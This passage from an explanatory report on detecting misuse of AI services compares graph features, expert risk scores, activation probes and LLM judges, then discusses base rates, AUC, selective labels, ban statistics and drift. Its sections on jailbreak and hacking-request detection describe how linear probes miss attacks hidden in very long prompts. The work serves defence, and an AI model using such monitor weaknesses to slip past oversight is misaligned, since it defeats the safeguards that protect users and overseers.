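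Giving the model information about other sessions raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.823. The researchers linked each session to earlier ones that shared its account, device or internet address, then trained a graph neural network, which combines a session's features with those of the sessions linked to it. Adding what the bank already knew about fraud in the linked sessions raised the AUC to 0.845. The test covered five months that came after the training data, so the links stayed useful for at least that long. More elaborate graph networks did little better than the simplest one.

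The information about past fraud consists of four numbers: how many linked sessions have a known outcome, how many of those were fraudulent, what share that is, and whether there was any fraud at all. If the bank knows the outcome of five earlier sessions on the same device and two were fraudulent, the numbers are 5, 2, 0.4 and 1. An analyst could add them as four ordinary columns to a logistic regression or to boosted trees. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues did neither, so we don't know how much of the gain required a graph network. Their results suggest that a bank with boosted trees gains little from a more complex formula on the same columns. They did not test logistic regression at all, so we don't know whether it would have done as well as boosted trees.

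Facebook had already used information about linked accounts. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for finding fake, hijacked, spamming and scamming accounts that the company's other defences had missed. The paper compares the system with a more traditional classifier that used about 100 facts about the account itself, such as its number of friends. The new system used more than 20,000 facts about the people, groups, devices and internet addresses connected to the account, such as the average age of its friends' accounts.

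| Classifier | Features | AUC | Abusive accounts caught at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | The account itself | 0.81 | Never reached 95% precision |
| Neural network | Linked people and things | 0.89 | 22% |
| Neural network, then boosted trees | Linked people and things | 0.90 | 50% |

In the full system, a neural network first learns to compress the 20,000 facts into 32 numbers. It trains on a very large number of accounts with labels that are easy to collect but less reliable, such as reports from other users. Boosted trees then learn from those 32 numbers, using 240,000 accounts that Facebook's reviewers had labelled. This last stage has seven small trees, while the traditional classifier had 200 larger ones. Facebook had moved most of the complexity from the final formula into the features.

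The comparison between the traditional classifier and the neural network is not a clean test of features, because the formula and the labels changed too. The two versions of the new system do share the same features. Adding the reviewers' labels and the second stage raised the AUC by only 0.01, yet it more than doubled the share of abusive accounts caught at 95% precision. A company that compared classifiers only by AUC would have overlooked most of this improvement. (Half of the accounts in the test set were abusive, which makes 95% precision much easier to reach than it would be across the whole site.)

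Xu and colleagues deliberately left out facts about the account itself. In an experimental spam detector, whether a user had posted a link came to dominate the model, which then flagged almost everyone who posted links. An AI company could make the same mistake with a feature such as "asks about malware", which would flag many hackers along with the security professionals who work to stop them.

### A score built by investigators

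CrowdStrike sells software that protects companies from hackers. Attackers sometimes get into a customer's account and switch off its defences, or use the product to test whether it detects their methods. This abuse is rare and much of it involves actions that honest users also take, as on an AI service.

Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, describe how the company looks for it. They had only 28 known cases for their main test, too few to train a complex classifier on labelled examples. Investigators instead ranked risk factors from "somewhat good" to "extremely bad". They might rank a suspicious VPN (a service that hides a user's internet address) as very bad and the creation of a new user as slightly bad. If k factors of the same rank are present, they contribute

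W × (1 − e^(−αk))

where W is the weight of that rank and α sets how quickly further factors lose their effect. If α is 1, one factor contributes 63% of W, two contribute 86% and three contribute 95%. The worst rank present counts most, less serious ranks add smaller amounts, and good factors subtract from the total.

The company calculates such a score for each of five data sources, including the user's browser, internet address and recent actions. It then combines them in a weighted sum with an anomaly score, which measures how unusual an event is. An isolation forest produces the anomaly score by splitting the data at random and counting the splits needed to separate an event from all the others. Fewer splits mean a more unusual event. This method needs no labels, but unusual events are often innocent. For example, an employee on a rare company VPN may be doing nothing wrong. On past data,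 the most unusual 20% of events included every known case of abuse, while the top 2.5% included about 40% of them.

The scores for the data sources resemble Dawes's improper linear models because experts decide whether each factor is good or bad and roughly how much it matters. However, the company tunes the sizes of the weights on past cases.

Drew and colleagues report that the system finds abuse about ten times more effectively than the company's older alert rules. That figure comes from 28 known cases, of which the new system caught 11 (39%) and the old rules caught 1 (4%). They had also tuned the system's weights on the same historical data. A five-month live trial is better evidence. Investigators confirmed abuse in 23 of the 173 alerts they reviewed from the new system (13.3%), compared with 71 of 1,925 alerts from the old rules (3.7%). Precision was therefore about 3.6 times as high,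 but the comparison is rough because investigators reviewed different shares of the two sets of alerts. The old rules for serious alerts had missed 19 of those 23 cases.

Much of the gain may have come from combining evidence, since the old rules often used one data source at a time. The researchers did not compare their score with a logistic regression or a neural network on the same features, so the result is weak evidence about which formula is best. It does show that a company with only a few dozen confirmed cases of some kind of misuse can start by having investigators rank the warning signs. The company can fit the weights properly once it has more cases.

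### Turning text into features

Much of the evidence about an account on an AI service is unstructured text, but a language model can turn it into variables that a formula can use. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) tested this on messages to medical-training chatbots, including some jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards).

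A language model rated each message on four linguistic features, and a second classifier combined the ratings. In a cross-validated comparison of seven classifiers, logistic regression was competitive with random forests and boosted trees. A weighted sum of the four ratings seems able to separate the two classes almost completely. The classifiers did slightly better with the original annotations than with the language model's ratings, so errors in the ratings reduced accuracy whichever classifier was used.

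A probe skips the written ratings and uses the language model's internal numbers. A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, each layer of the model computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Let xⱼ be the list for token j in one layer, and let w be a list of learned weights of the same length. The product w·xⱼ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. A mean-pooled linear probe averages these sums over all n tokens:

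f = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

The probe then adds an intercept, b, and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function. Averaging the weighted sums gives the same result as averaging the activations and then weighting them, so this probe is an ordinary logistic regression whose features are the average activations. It differs from the formula for the toy account only in having thousands of features instead of three.

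The final rule can be this simple because a language model with billions of parameters has already turned the text into useful numbers, called activations. A good result for a linear probe is therefore no evidence that simple methods would work without the language model. The probe adds very little computation, because the language model already computes the activations when it answers the user.

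### Linear probes, complex probes and LLM judges

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, to detect requests for help with hacking. They compared linear probes with more complex ones and with three Gemini models prompted as judges. Their attention probe passes the model's activations through a small neural network and learns which tokens to weight most. A rolling version does this within every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest score.

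The first three columns of figures below give the share of attacks that each classifier missed. The last gives a weighted error that also counts false alarms, weighting those on everyday prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Classifier | Short prompts | Conversations | Very long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
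| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 27.4% | 55.4% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 20.9% | 13.4% | 2.2% |

On short prompts, the linear probe missed only somewhat more attacks than the best classifiers and fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it missed 99% of attacks in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

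Averaging explains the failure. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 10, each harmless token scores −1, and b is 0. In a prompt with 50 harmful and 50 harmless tokens, the average is 4.5 and the probability of harm is 99%. With the same 50 harmful tokens and 9,950 harmless ones, the average is about −0.9 and the probability is 28%. The added harmless tokens lower the average, much as many harmless requests lower the violation rate of a busy account that also makes a few bad ones.

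Using the highest score instead of the average can reduce missed attacks, but it can also cause many false alarms. Kramár and colleagues also tried a linear probe that takes the peak of a moving average over the tokens. It missed only 1.7% of the attacks in very long prompts, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. A long conversation gives the probe many chances to produce one high score by accident.

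A more complex formula was one way to avoid this trade-off, and more suitable training data was another. The probes in the table were trained only on shorter inputs. When the researchers added very long prompts to an attention probe's training data, the probe missed 1.3% of the long attacks instead of 88%, though the training cost 22 times as much. So part of the formula's apparent weakness came from using it on inputs unlike its training data.

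Kramár and colleagues write that a variant of the rolling probe outperforms all the language models. In their own results, however, its weighted error is 2.5%, higher than Flash's and Pro's. The uncertainty is large enough that the order could differ in another test, but the claim that the probe is better has little support.

General language models can also beat classifiers built to detect misuse. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 4, Meta's open model for content moderation, did worse than every general model prompted as a judge. Some specialised systems caught none of the openly harmful prompts in certain categories. This favours using a complex model to read the text, whatever formula later combines its findings.

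### Using a probe to decide when to ask a language model

Having a language model judge every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade that starts with the probe, which needs less. The cascade treats prompts whose probe score is below a lower threshold as harmless and those above an upper threshold as harmful, and it sends those in between to an LLM judge.

The cascade's error was lowest when Gemini 2.5 Flash judged about 8% of the prompts, and was then lower than the error of either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could beat Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The researchers chose the best settings using the test results, and many of the error bars overlap, so the cost saving is more certain than the accuracy gain.

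Anthropic has tested a similar design for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people hired to attack the safeguards had tried to get harmful answers. The probe did almost as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

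This probe is linear, like the one that failed on long prompts in the Gemini study, but it has better features and training. It uses the activations from every layer instead of one, and results got worse when the researchers removed layers. Training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time instead of over the whole text. It also gives the most weight to the places with the highest harm scores, which teaches the probe to avoid stray high scores in harmless text. Without either of these changes, more attacks succeeded. The tests stopped at 20,000 tokens, so we don't know whether the probe would also work on prompts fifty times as long.

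The best results came from combining the probe with the Haiku classifier. If z stands for a score before its conversion into a probability, the final system uses

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(Haiku)

Equal weights were also close to the best, another example of the flat maximum. Adding the probe to the Haiku classifier helped more than adding a separate language model, apparently because the probe's scores overlapped less with Haiku's, as Hand's formula for combining features would predict.

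In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the Haiku classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. The combined system used about one fortieth as much computation as an earlier system that ran a language model on every exchange.

Some researchers use complex probes without checking whether simpler ones would do. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a six-layer neural network on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The network's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 83% and 84% on two public benchmarks, competitive with moderation models several hundred times its size. They conclude that Llama stores information about harm in linearly separable form. If so, a logistic regression should have done about as well as the network, but they did not test one.

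### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Probes may learn to recognise alarming language instead of harm. To prevent this, Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained logistic-regression probes on four open models with 450 prompts in which alarming words appear in both the safe and the unsafe class. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but the same question about a person is not.

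On new prompts of the same kind, the probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for a logistic regression classifier that used only the text. On prompts from other sources, the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84 and the text classifier to 0.64. For one of the four models, the probe was barely better than the text classifier. Tsatsos also describes a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues in which simple word counts matched probes at detecting malicious prompts, but both did badly on new kinds of data.

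With a probability threshold of 0.5, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts from the other sources and at most 3% of ordinary requests, but they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that only sound harmful. A threshold chosen to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in the original set caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts from the other sources.

The probes kept working when Tsatsos applied them to newer models derived from the ones they were trained on. On the original kind of prompt, the change in AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. But on one group of these newer models, the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. A company that updates its model may be able to keep its probe, but it should recheck the threshold.

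A company can train on far more than 450 prompts and should get better results. It would still need to test its probe on harmless requests from security staff, doctors and novelists, because these are a small share of all traffic and have little effect on an overall average.

### From prompts to accounts

The probes in these studies all classify prompts, conversations or single exchanges. A company still has to combine thousands of such scores into one score for the account, and counting flags can badly misrank accounts. A computer security teacher might send 100 harmless prompts that sound harmful. At the rates Tsatsos found, a probe would flag 29 to 42 of them. A criminal who sends 20 harmful prompts and 80 ordinary ones would get 12 to 19 flags. The teacher therefore looks worse by both the number and the share of prompts flagged.

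More data from the same teacher would not help, because the probe makes the same kind of mistake each time. A more complex formula would not help much either if its only inputs were the number of flags and prompts, since some criminals have the same figures as the teacher. The company needs another input, such as whether the user has verified their profession or whether any of the requests named a real target. With that input, a logistic regression could rank the two accounts correctly.

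A modest set of features may be enough to flag misuse of an AI service, but only after someone has built good features, which for text usually requires a language model. Even then, a complex classifier is worth trying on the same features, because the random forest performed best on the Twitter data. A company with enough labelled accounts could repeat Katyal's experiment on them.

 

The company could fit both formulas to message flags alone, and then to the flags plus a language model's answers about the whole account. It should compare the results by precision among the accounts its staff have time to review, because at Facebook the AUC barely changed while the number of abusive accounts caught at high precision more than doubled.

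## Rare misuse and unreliable labels

The second premise is that the company has sound labels, meaning it knows which past accounts misused the service. Sound labels are harder to get when misuse is rare. Suppose 1 account in 1,000 misuses the service, and the company catches every one but also wrongly labels 1 innocent account in 1,000 as a misuser. About half of the accounts labeled as misusers are then innocent. Rarity also raises the standard a classifier must meet to be worth using.

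### Meehl and Rosen on base rates

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, compared psychological tests with giving every patient the more common diagnosis, which requires no test. They argued that a test is efficient only if it produces more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone. Nobody could tell whether most published tests met this standard, because the publications almost never gave the base rate.

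Let P be the base rate, p₁ the test's recall and p₂ its false positive rate. Assuming that nobody has a rare condition gets every true case wrong, so the share of errors is P. Using the test gives an error share of P(1 − p₁) + (1 − P)p₂. The test therefore makes fewer errors only when

P × p₁ > (1 − P) × p₂

The left side is the share of people the test flags correctly, and the right side is the share it flags wrongly. So a test for a rare condition reduces total errors only if its precision is above 50%.

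Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, describes a sign that appears in 85% of psychotic patients and 15% of other patients, in a setting where 10% of patients are psychotic. Among 1,000 patients, it misses 15 of the 100 psychotic ones and wrongly flags 135 of the other 900, for a total of 150 errors, while calling nobody psychotic would produce only 100. Even improving a test can increase total errors. If a new version of a schizophrenia index detects 20 percentage points more of the true cases but also flags 5 points more of the other patients, then among 1,000 outpatients, 10% of whom have schizophrenia, it finds 20 more true cases and adds 45 false positives.

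This also happens with real tests. *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016) tabulates results for one scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. When 45% of the people tested were positive, the scale classified 82% of people correctly, compared with 55% for assuming that nobody was positive. When 16% were positive, the scale still detected every positive case but classified only 74% of people correctly, compared with 84% for the same assumption. With a stricter cut-off, the scale only matched that 84%.

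Counting errors treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Meehl notes that anyone who disagrees can weight the two errors differently in the inequality. If they consider a missed case k times as bad as a false alarm, they multiply the left side by k, and a test with low precision may be worth using.

Vanderplas and Vanderplas, in *Multiple-Versus Single-Index Predictors of Dangerousness, Suicide, and Other Rare Behaviors*, object that the problem arises only when the prediction relies on a single index. In their example, with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a rule combining three variables correctly identified 70% of the positive cases and all of the negative ones. Combining signals can help. In one of Vrieze's examples, a positive test raises a patient's probability of disease from 1% to only 8%, but a positive result on a second, independent test would raise it to 55%.

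Meehl and Rosen's inequality applies to any rule, however many variables it uses. With 70% recall and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the false positive rate must be below 0.07% for most flags to be correct. A rule that produces no false positives among n negative cases could still plausibly have a false positive rate of up to about 3/n, so it would need a clean record on more than 4,000 negative cases to show that its rate is low enough.

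### Ten million accounts

Suppose an AI service has 10 million accounts, 1 in 1,000 of them misuse it, and a classifier detects 90% of those. It finds 9,000 of the 10,000 misusers. The number of innocent accounts it flags depends on its false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,900 | 8% | 100,900 |
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 47% | 10,990 |
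| 0.01% | 999 | 90% | 1,999 |

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula:

precision = (P × recall) / (P × recall + (1 − P) × false positive rate)

Even a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% narrowly fails Meehl and Rosen's test, because it makes slightly more errors than the 10,000 that would result from flagging nobody. A company might still reasonably use it to choose accounts for a closer look, since it flags about 1.1 innocent accounts for each misuser it finds, compared with 11.1 at a false positive rate of 1%.

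### Why AUC hides the difference

Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% removes about 90,000 wrongful flags, but it barely changes the AUC. AUC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. False positive rates between 0 and 1% take up a hundredth of the width of that graph, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC.

To put numbers on this, suppose the curve rises in a straight line to 90% recall at a false positive rate of f, then in another straight line to the corner where the classifier flags everyone. The area is

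AUC = 0.95 − 0.5f

This gives 0.945 when f is 1% and 0.9495 when f is 0.1%.

The worse classifier, A, can easily make up the missing 0.0045 of AUC elsewhere on the curve. If A detects 91.8% of misusers at a 10% false positive rate, instead of the 90.9% that a straight line would give, it has the same AUC as the better classifier, B. No company would use that threshold, because it would flag about a million innocent accounts.

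| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.9495 | 0.9495 |
| Precision at 90% recall | 8% | 47% |
| Average precision | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Misusers among the 10,000 highest-scoring accounts | About 830 | About 4,700 |

This weakens the argument for simple formulas based on the 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues, in which logistic regression and machine learning tied on AUC. A company that acts only on the highest scores could still find either one much better than the other. On the loan records, the complex classifiers' advantage was more impressive in average precision than in AUC.

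### Measures that reveal it

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) argues there are no grounds for calling AUC misleading when events are rare, and *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) points out that AUC means the same thing at every base rate. Both are right about what AUC measures, but a company with enough staff to review 10,000 accounts needs to know how many of the 10,000 highest-scoring accounts belong to misusers.

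Average precision comes closer to answering that. It gives extra weight to thresholds at which the classifier flags few accounts. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* rejects the common claim that it focuses on the positive cases. According to *Resolving power* (2023), average precision and AUC can rank two classifiers differently only when the classifiers' curves cross, as A's and B's do, and average precision then favours the one that does better at low false positive rates.

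A company can also limit the share of its flags that may be wrong and compare how many misusers each classifier finds within that limit. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) recommends this approach when false detections must be controlled. If the company allows up to 60% of its flags to be wrong, B can find 90% of the misusers and A can find none, because A's precision never reaches 40%. Facebook's measure, the share of abusive accounts caught at 95% precision, works the same way.

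Precision depends on the base rate of abuse in the test data. Half the accounts in Facebook's test set were abusive. A classifier with 95% precision on that set would have a precision of only about 2% on a service where 1 account in 1,000 is abusive, if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same.

All of these measures also require correct labels for the highest-scoring accounts. Suppose an older system missed half of the 10,000 misusers, and the company recorded those 5,000 as innocent. Classifier B flags 4,500 of those 5,000, and each counts as a false positive. Its measured precision is 24% instead of 47%, so the company would underrate B for finding misusers the old system missed.

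### Where the labels come from

An AI company gets many of its labels from its own enforcement. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists the sources of the company's flags: Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations, checks of uploaded images against databases of known child abuse material, and reports from users. Reviewers confirm or reject some flags, and successful appeals correct some of the mistakes. Reviewers usually don't examine accounts that are never flagged.

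Statisticians call labels selective when they exist only for cases an earlier system selected for examination. Online shops also have selective labels. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) explains that a shop learns about fraud from its investigators and from automatic escalations, but automatically blocking a suspicious order prevents the escalation that might have shown whether it was fraudulent. If the shop records every blocked order as fraud, it trains its next model on the last one's false positives, a cycle that *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulates.

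That simulation assumes that people eventually find out whether the cases a system lets through were innocent. This is often true at a bank, because customers notice missing money and complain. But the victim of a romance scam rarely knows whether the scammer used an AI service, or which one, so an AI company often labels an account "innocent" only because nobody investigated it.

### How a new model copies the old one's blind spots

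Suppose the 10,000 misusers are 5,000 hackers, whose requests the model often refuses, and 5,000 fraudsters, whose requests it rarely refuses. The old rule, which counts refusals, catches 4,000 of the hackers and none of the fraudsters, and the company labels everyone else innocent. A new classifier trained on these labels learns to treat typical fraudster behaviour as innocent. When the company tests the classifier on labels made the same way, it may seem to find nearly every misuser, although it finds only about 40%.

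When the labels come from an old rule's decisions, a more complex formula doesn't help, because it only copies the rule more exactly. Selective labels can also distort the comparison between simple and complex formulas. If the old rule was a weighted sum of signals, like the abuse score in Microsoft's tool for its customers, a logistic regression on the same signals can reproduce its decisions almost perfectly, so a complex classifier has almost no room to do better. If the labels came from an LLM judge, the complex classifier might score higher because it copies the judge's mistakes more closely. In both cases the company would be measuring how well each formula imitates an earlier system.

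The company could instead train only on accounts that someone has investigated. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, study this approach for insurance claims, using models such as logistic regression. They prove that an insurer can fit the model as if it had picked claims to investigate at random, as long as it picks them using only what it has already observed.

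The insurer may never collect the cases that would correct a wrong weight, because it doesn't investigate claims whose only signal is one it believes is harmless. In the simulations, always investigating the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud could fail to reach the correct weights. Choosing claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted probability, appeared to succeed. Revelas and colleagues only conjecture the general conditions for success.

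### Reviewing a random sample

The randomised rule moves some reviews away from the top of the list. Suppose 100,000 accounts each have a predicted probability of misuse of 5%, and the other 9.9 million each have 0.01%. With 1,000 reviews to spend:

| How the company chooses accounts | Reviews of high-scoring accounts | Reviews of low-scoring accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 1,000 | 0 |
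| In proportion to the score | About 835 | About 165 |
| Completely at random | About 10 | About 990 |

Reviewing accounts chosen completely at random gives the least biased picture of misuse but finds very little of it. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) says this approach is impractical for any real fraud detection system. A company can still spend a small part of its review time on a random sample and the rest on the accounts with the highest scores.

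However, a small random sample will probably reveal undetected misuse only if it is common. If reviewers examine 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged accounts and find no misuse, the true rate could still plausibly be 3 in 10,000, or about 3,000 accounts on a service with 10 million. An LLM judge could read a much larger sample first and pass anything suspicious to a person, but accounts whose misuse the judge missed would then be wrongly labeled benign.

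Checking accounts that the company has already banned takes much less work. By carefully reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen bans, the company could estimate the share that were wrong to within about three percentage points. The reviewers should not know why the classifier flagged an account, because they may then just agree with the classifier.

### Anthropic's enforcement figures

Published enforcement figures cannot replace such a sample. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company overturned 42,000 bans, equal to 10.6% of the appeals and 0.37% of the bans.

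Both percentages are, at best, poor estimates of the share of bans that were wrong. The 0.37% is probably too low, since it counts a ban as correct whenever the user didn't appeal, and about 96.5% of bans led to no appeal. Neither percentage is the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent accounts that were banned, because the figures don't include the number of innocent accounts.

If the 10.6% applied to every ban, about 1.2 million bans would be wrongful. That is probably too high, because innocent users have more reason to appeal than people who run accounts in bulk. But innocent users sometimes don't appeal, and reviewers can reject honest appeals or accept dishonest ones. If the service had 100 million innocent accounts (an invented number), the false positive rate would be 0.04% with 42,000 wrongful bans and 1.2% with 1.2 million.

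Anthropic may also ban accounts for reasons other than misuse, such as breaching its terms of service or using Claude from a country where it doesn't offer the service. It could correctly ban a student in such a country who uses Claude for homework. If the company trained a misuse classifier on all its bans without separating the reasons, the classifier could learn to treat signs of being in that country as signs of misuse.

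The figures for earlier periods look quite different:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals | Share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

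In the first half of 2026, bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold from the previous half-year, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. A larger share of the bans may have been mistakes. The company may also have judged appeals more generously, or banned more people on grounds that are easy to disprove, such as their location.

A change in the listed reasons for bans does not explain the jump. Anthropic mentioned only its usage policy with the figures for both late 2024 and early 2025. It added the terms of service and the regional policy with the figures for late 2025, when the share of successful appeals was still about 3%.

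### Google's wrongful suspension

In November 2026 Google disabled the account of Noah Dunnagan, a programmer who was trying to use its coding tool, Antigravity. Google claimed in its notice that a bot had created the account or used it alongside many other accounts, according to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026). Dunnagan later explained that activating a trial after a long period of inactivity had set off the fraud detection (Faisal, *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake*, 2026).

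According to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026), Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and blamed systems that look for hijacked accounts. Google also said the suspension had nothing to do with AI use, so this was not an error by an AI misuse classifier, but such a classifier could make the same kind of error.

An old account that suddenly becomes active fits a fraud pattern, since someone may have stolen it or kept it in reserve, but its owner may also have forgotten about it and come back. Suppose 1 account in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that 5% of fraudulent accounts and 0.1% of innocent ones show this pattern. The pattern is then 50 times as common among fraudulent accounts as among innocent ones, but about 95% of the accounts that show it are innocent.

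A signal this weak justifies a quick second check better than a suspension. Google is now expanding verification by text message so that more users can unlock their own accounts. *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google has also promised, in new terms, that users who break Antigravity's rules will lose access only to the coding tool, not to their whole Google account. That promise would not have helped Dunnagan, whose suspension came from account security.

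Dunnagan got the account back within a day, after millions of people had seen his post. Most users have only an appeal form. If one of them gives up on the appeal, the account may stay labeled as a bot, and a classifier trained on those labels would learn to flag people who return to old accounts.

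## When misuse patterns change over time

The third premise is that future accounts resemble past ones. A company trains its classifier on old accounts and uses it on new ones, and much can change in between even if nobody is trying to evade the classifier. The company releases new products, customers find new uses for them, and fraudsters switch schemes. Statisticians call these changes drift.

### Three kinds of drift

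Drift can occur in the features, in the base rate, or in the link between the features and misuse.

In feature drift, the mix of accounts changes, but an account with a given set of signals is as likely to be misusing the service as before. Suppose a company introduces a cheap student plan, and accounts that send a few short messages a day grow from a third of all accounts to two thirds. The classifier's probabilities can stay correct, but they may be less accurate for types of account that were rare in its training data.

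With base-rate drift, misuse becomes more or less common, but misusers and innocent users each behave as before. Suppose a rival service closes and misusers of every kind move from it to this one, doubling the odds that a random account is misusing the service. The odds then double for every account, whatever its signals. An analyst can correct a logistic regression for this by changing only the intercept:

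new b₀ = old b₀ + ln(new odds / old odds)

Doubling the odds adds 0.69 to z. For the toy account with all three signals, z rises from −1.5 to −0.81 and the probability of misuse rises from 18% to 31%. The ranking of accounts and the AUC stay the same. If the company keeps the same formula and threshold, recall and the false positive rate also stay the same, because they depend only on how misusers and innocent users behave. Precision rises because misusers make up a larger share of accounts.

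In link drift, the relationship between signals and misuse changes. In the toy formula, a spike in activity multiplies the odds of misuse by 2.7, which would be right if 2.7% of misusing accounts and 1% of innocent ones had spikes. The company then releases an agent that works through the night on its own, and heavy automated use becomes normal. If 22% of misusing accounts and 20% of innocent ones now have spikes, a spike should multiply the odds by only 1.1. The old formula still multiplies them by 2.7, now for a fifth of innocent accounts. Changing the intercept can't correct the weight on spikes, and the company needs newly labelled accounts to estimate the right one.

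### Why a random test hides drift

Researchers often test a classifier on a random fifth of their cases. Suppose a scam network runs 200 accounts in March, all using the same script. A random split puts about 160 of them in the training data and 40 in the test data, so the classifier can do well on the test by recognising the script. By April the network has gone, and recognising its script no longer helps. Training on January to March and testing on April would have shown this.

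In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) compared four methods on eight industrial data sets, with tasks such as predicting loan defaults and delivery times. They tested each method on time-ordered splits, where the test cases come later than the training cases, and on random splits of the same size. The ranking of the methods differed between the two kinds of split, and on most of the data sets boosted trees had a smaller lead over neural networks on the time-ordered splits. Rubachev and colleagues suspect that boosted trees do well on random splits partly by using patterns tied to a particular time.

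That might seem to favour simple formulas, but the linear model did badly on later data too. It had the worst average rank of the 18 methods in the main, time-ordered comparison. These are the AUCs for the three yes-or-no outcomes:

| What the model predicts | Linear model | XGBoost (boosted trees) | Plain neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting an insurance quote | 0.929 | 0.960 | 0.950 |
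| Redeeming a shop's offer | 0.567 | 0.576 | 0.602 |
| Defaulting on a loan | 0.817 | 0.867 | 0.855 |

The last row is relevant to the belief among lenders that simple regressions stay accurate for longer, which the comparison of 33 methods on loan records couldn't test. Here the test borrowers came later than the training borrowers, and boosted trees still led the linear model by 0.05. This is only one set of loans, with nearly 700 features. The researchers also ran four methods on random splits, but not the linear model, so we can't tell how much accuracy it lost over time. It may have lost less than boosted trees did, but it did not catch up.

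### Bitcoin fraud before and after a crackdown

A widely used Bitcoin dataset contains a more sudden change. It covers 49 periods of about two weeks each and includes 46,564 transactions that the analytics company Elliptic labelled as legal or illicit. Each transaction has 165 features, 71 of which summarise the transactions directly linked to it. Earlier researchers reported that graph neural networks, which learn from those links, outperformed methods that used only the features.

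Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, suspected that the networks had an unfair advantage because most had processed the whole graph during training. That graph included transactions from the test period, though not their labels. Maganti therefore trained on periods 1 to 34 alone, tested on periods 35 to 49, and repeated most of the experiments with ten random seeds. The F1 score below is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

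| Method | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.934 |
| XGBoost | 0.78 | 0.931 |
| GraphSAGE (graph network) | 0.69 | 0.928 |
| GAT (graph network) | 0.61 | 0.909 |
| Plain neural network | 0.55 | 0.889 |
| Logistic regression | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| GCN (graph network) | 0.50 | 0.882 |

The random forest beat every graph network. Its AUC was only slightly higher than GraphSAGE's, but its precision (the share of flagged transactions that were flagged correctly) was 96%, compared with GraphSAGE's 71%. These results may understate the random forest's lead, because Maganti used results from the test period to decide when to stop training the neural networks.

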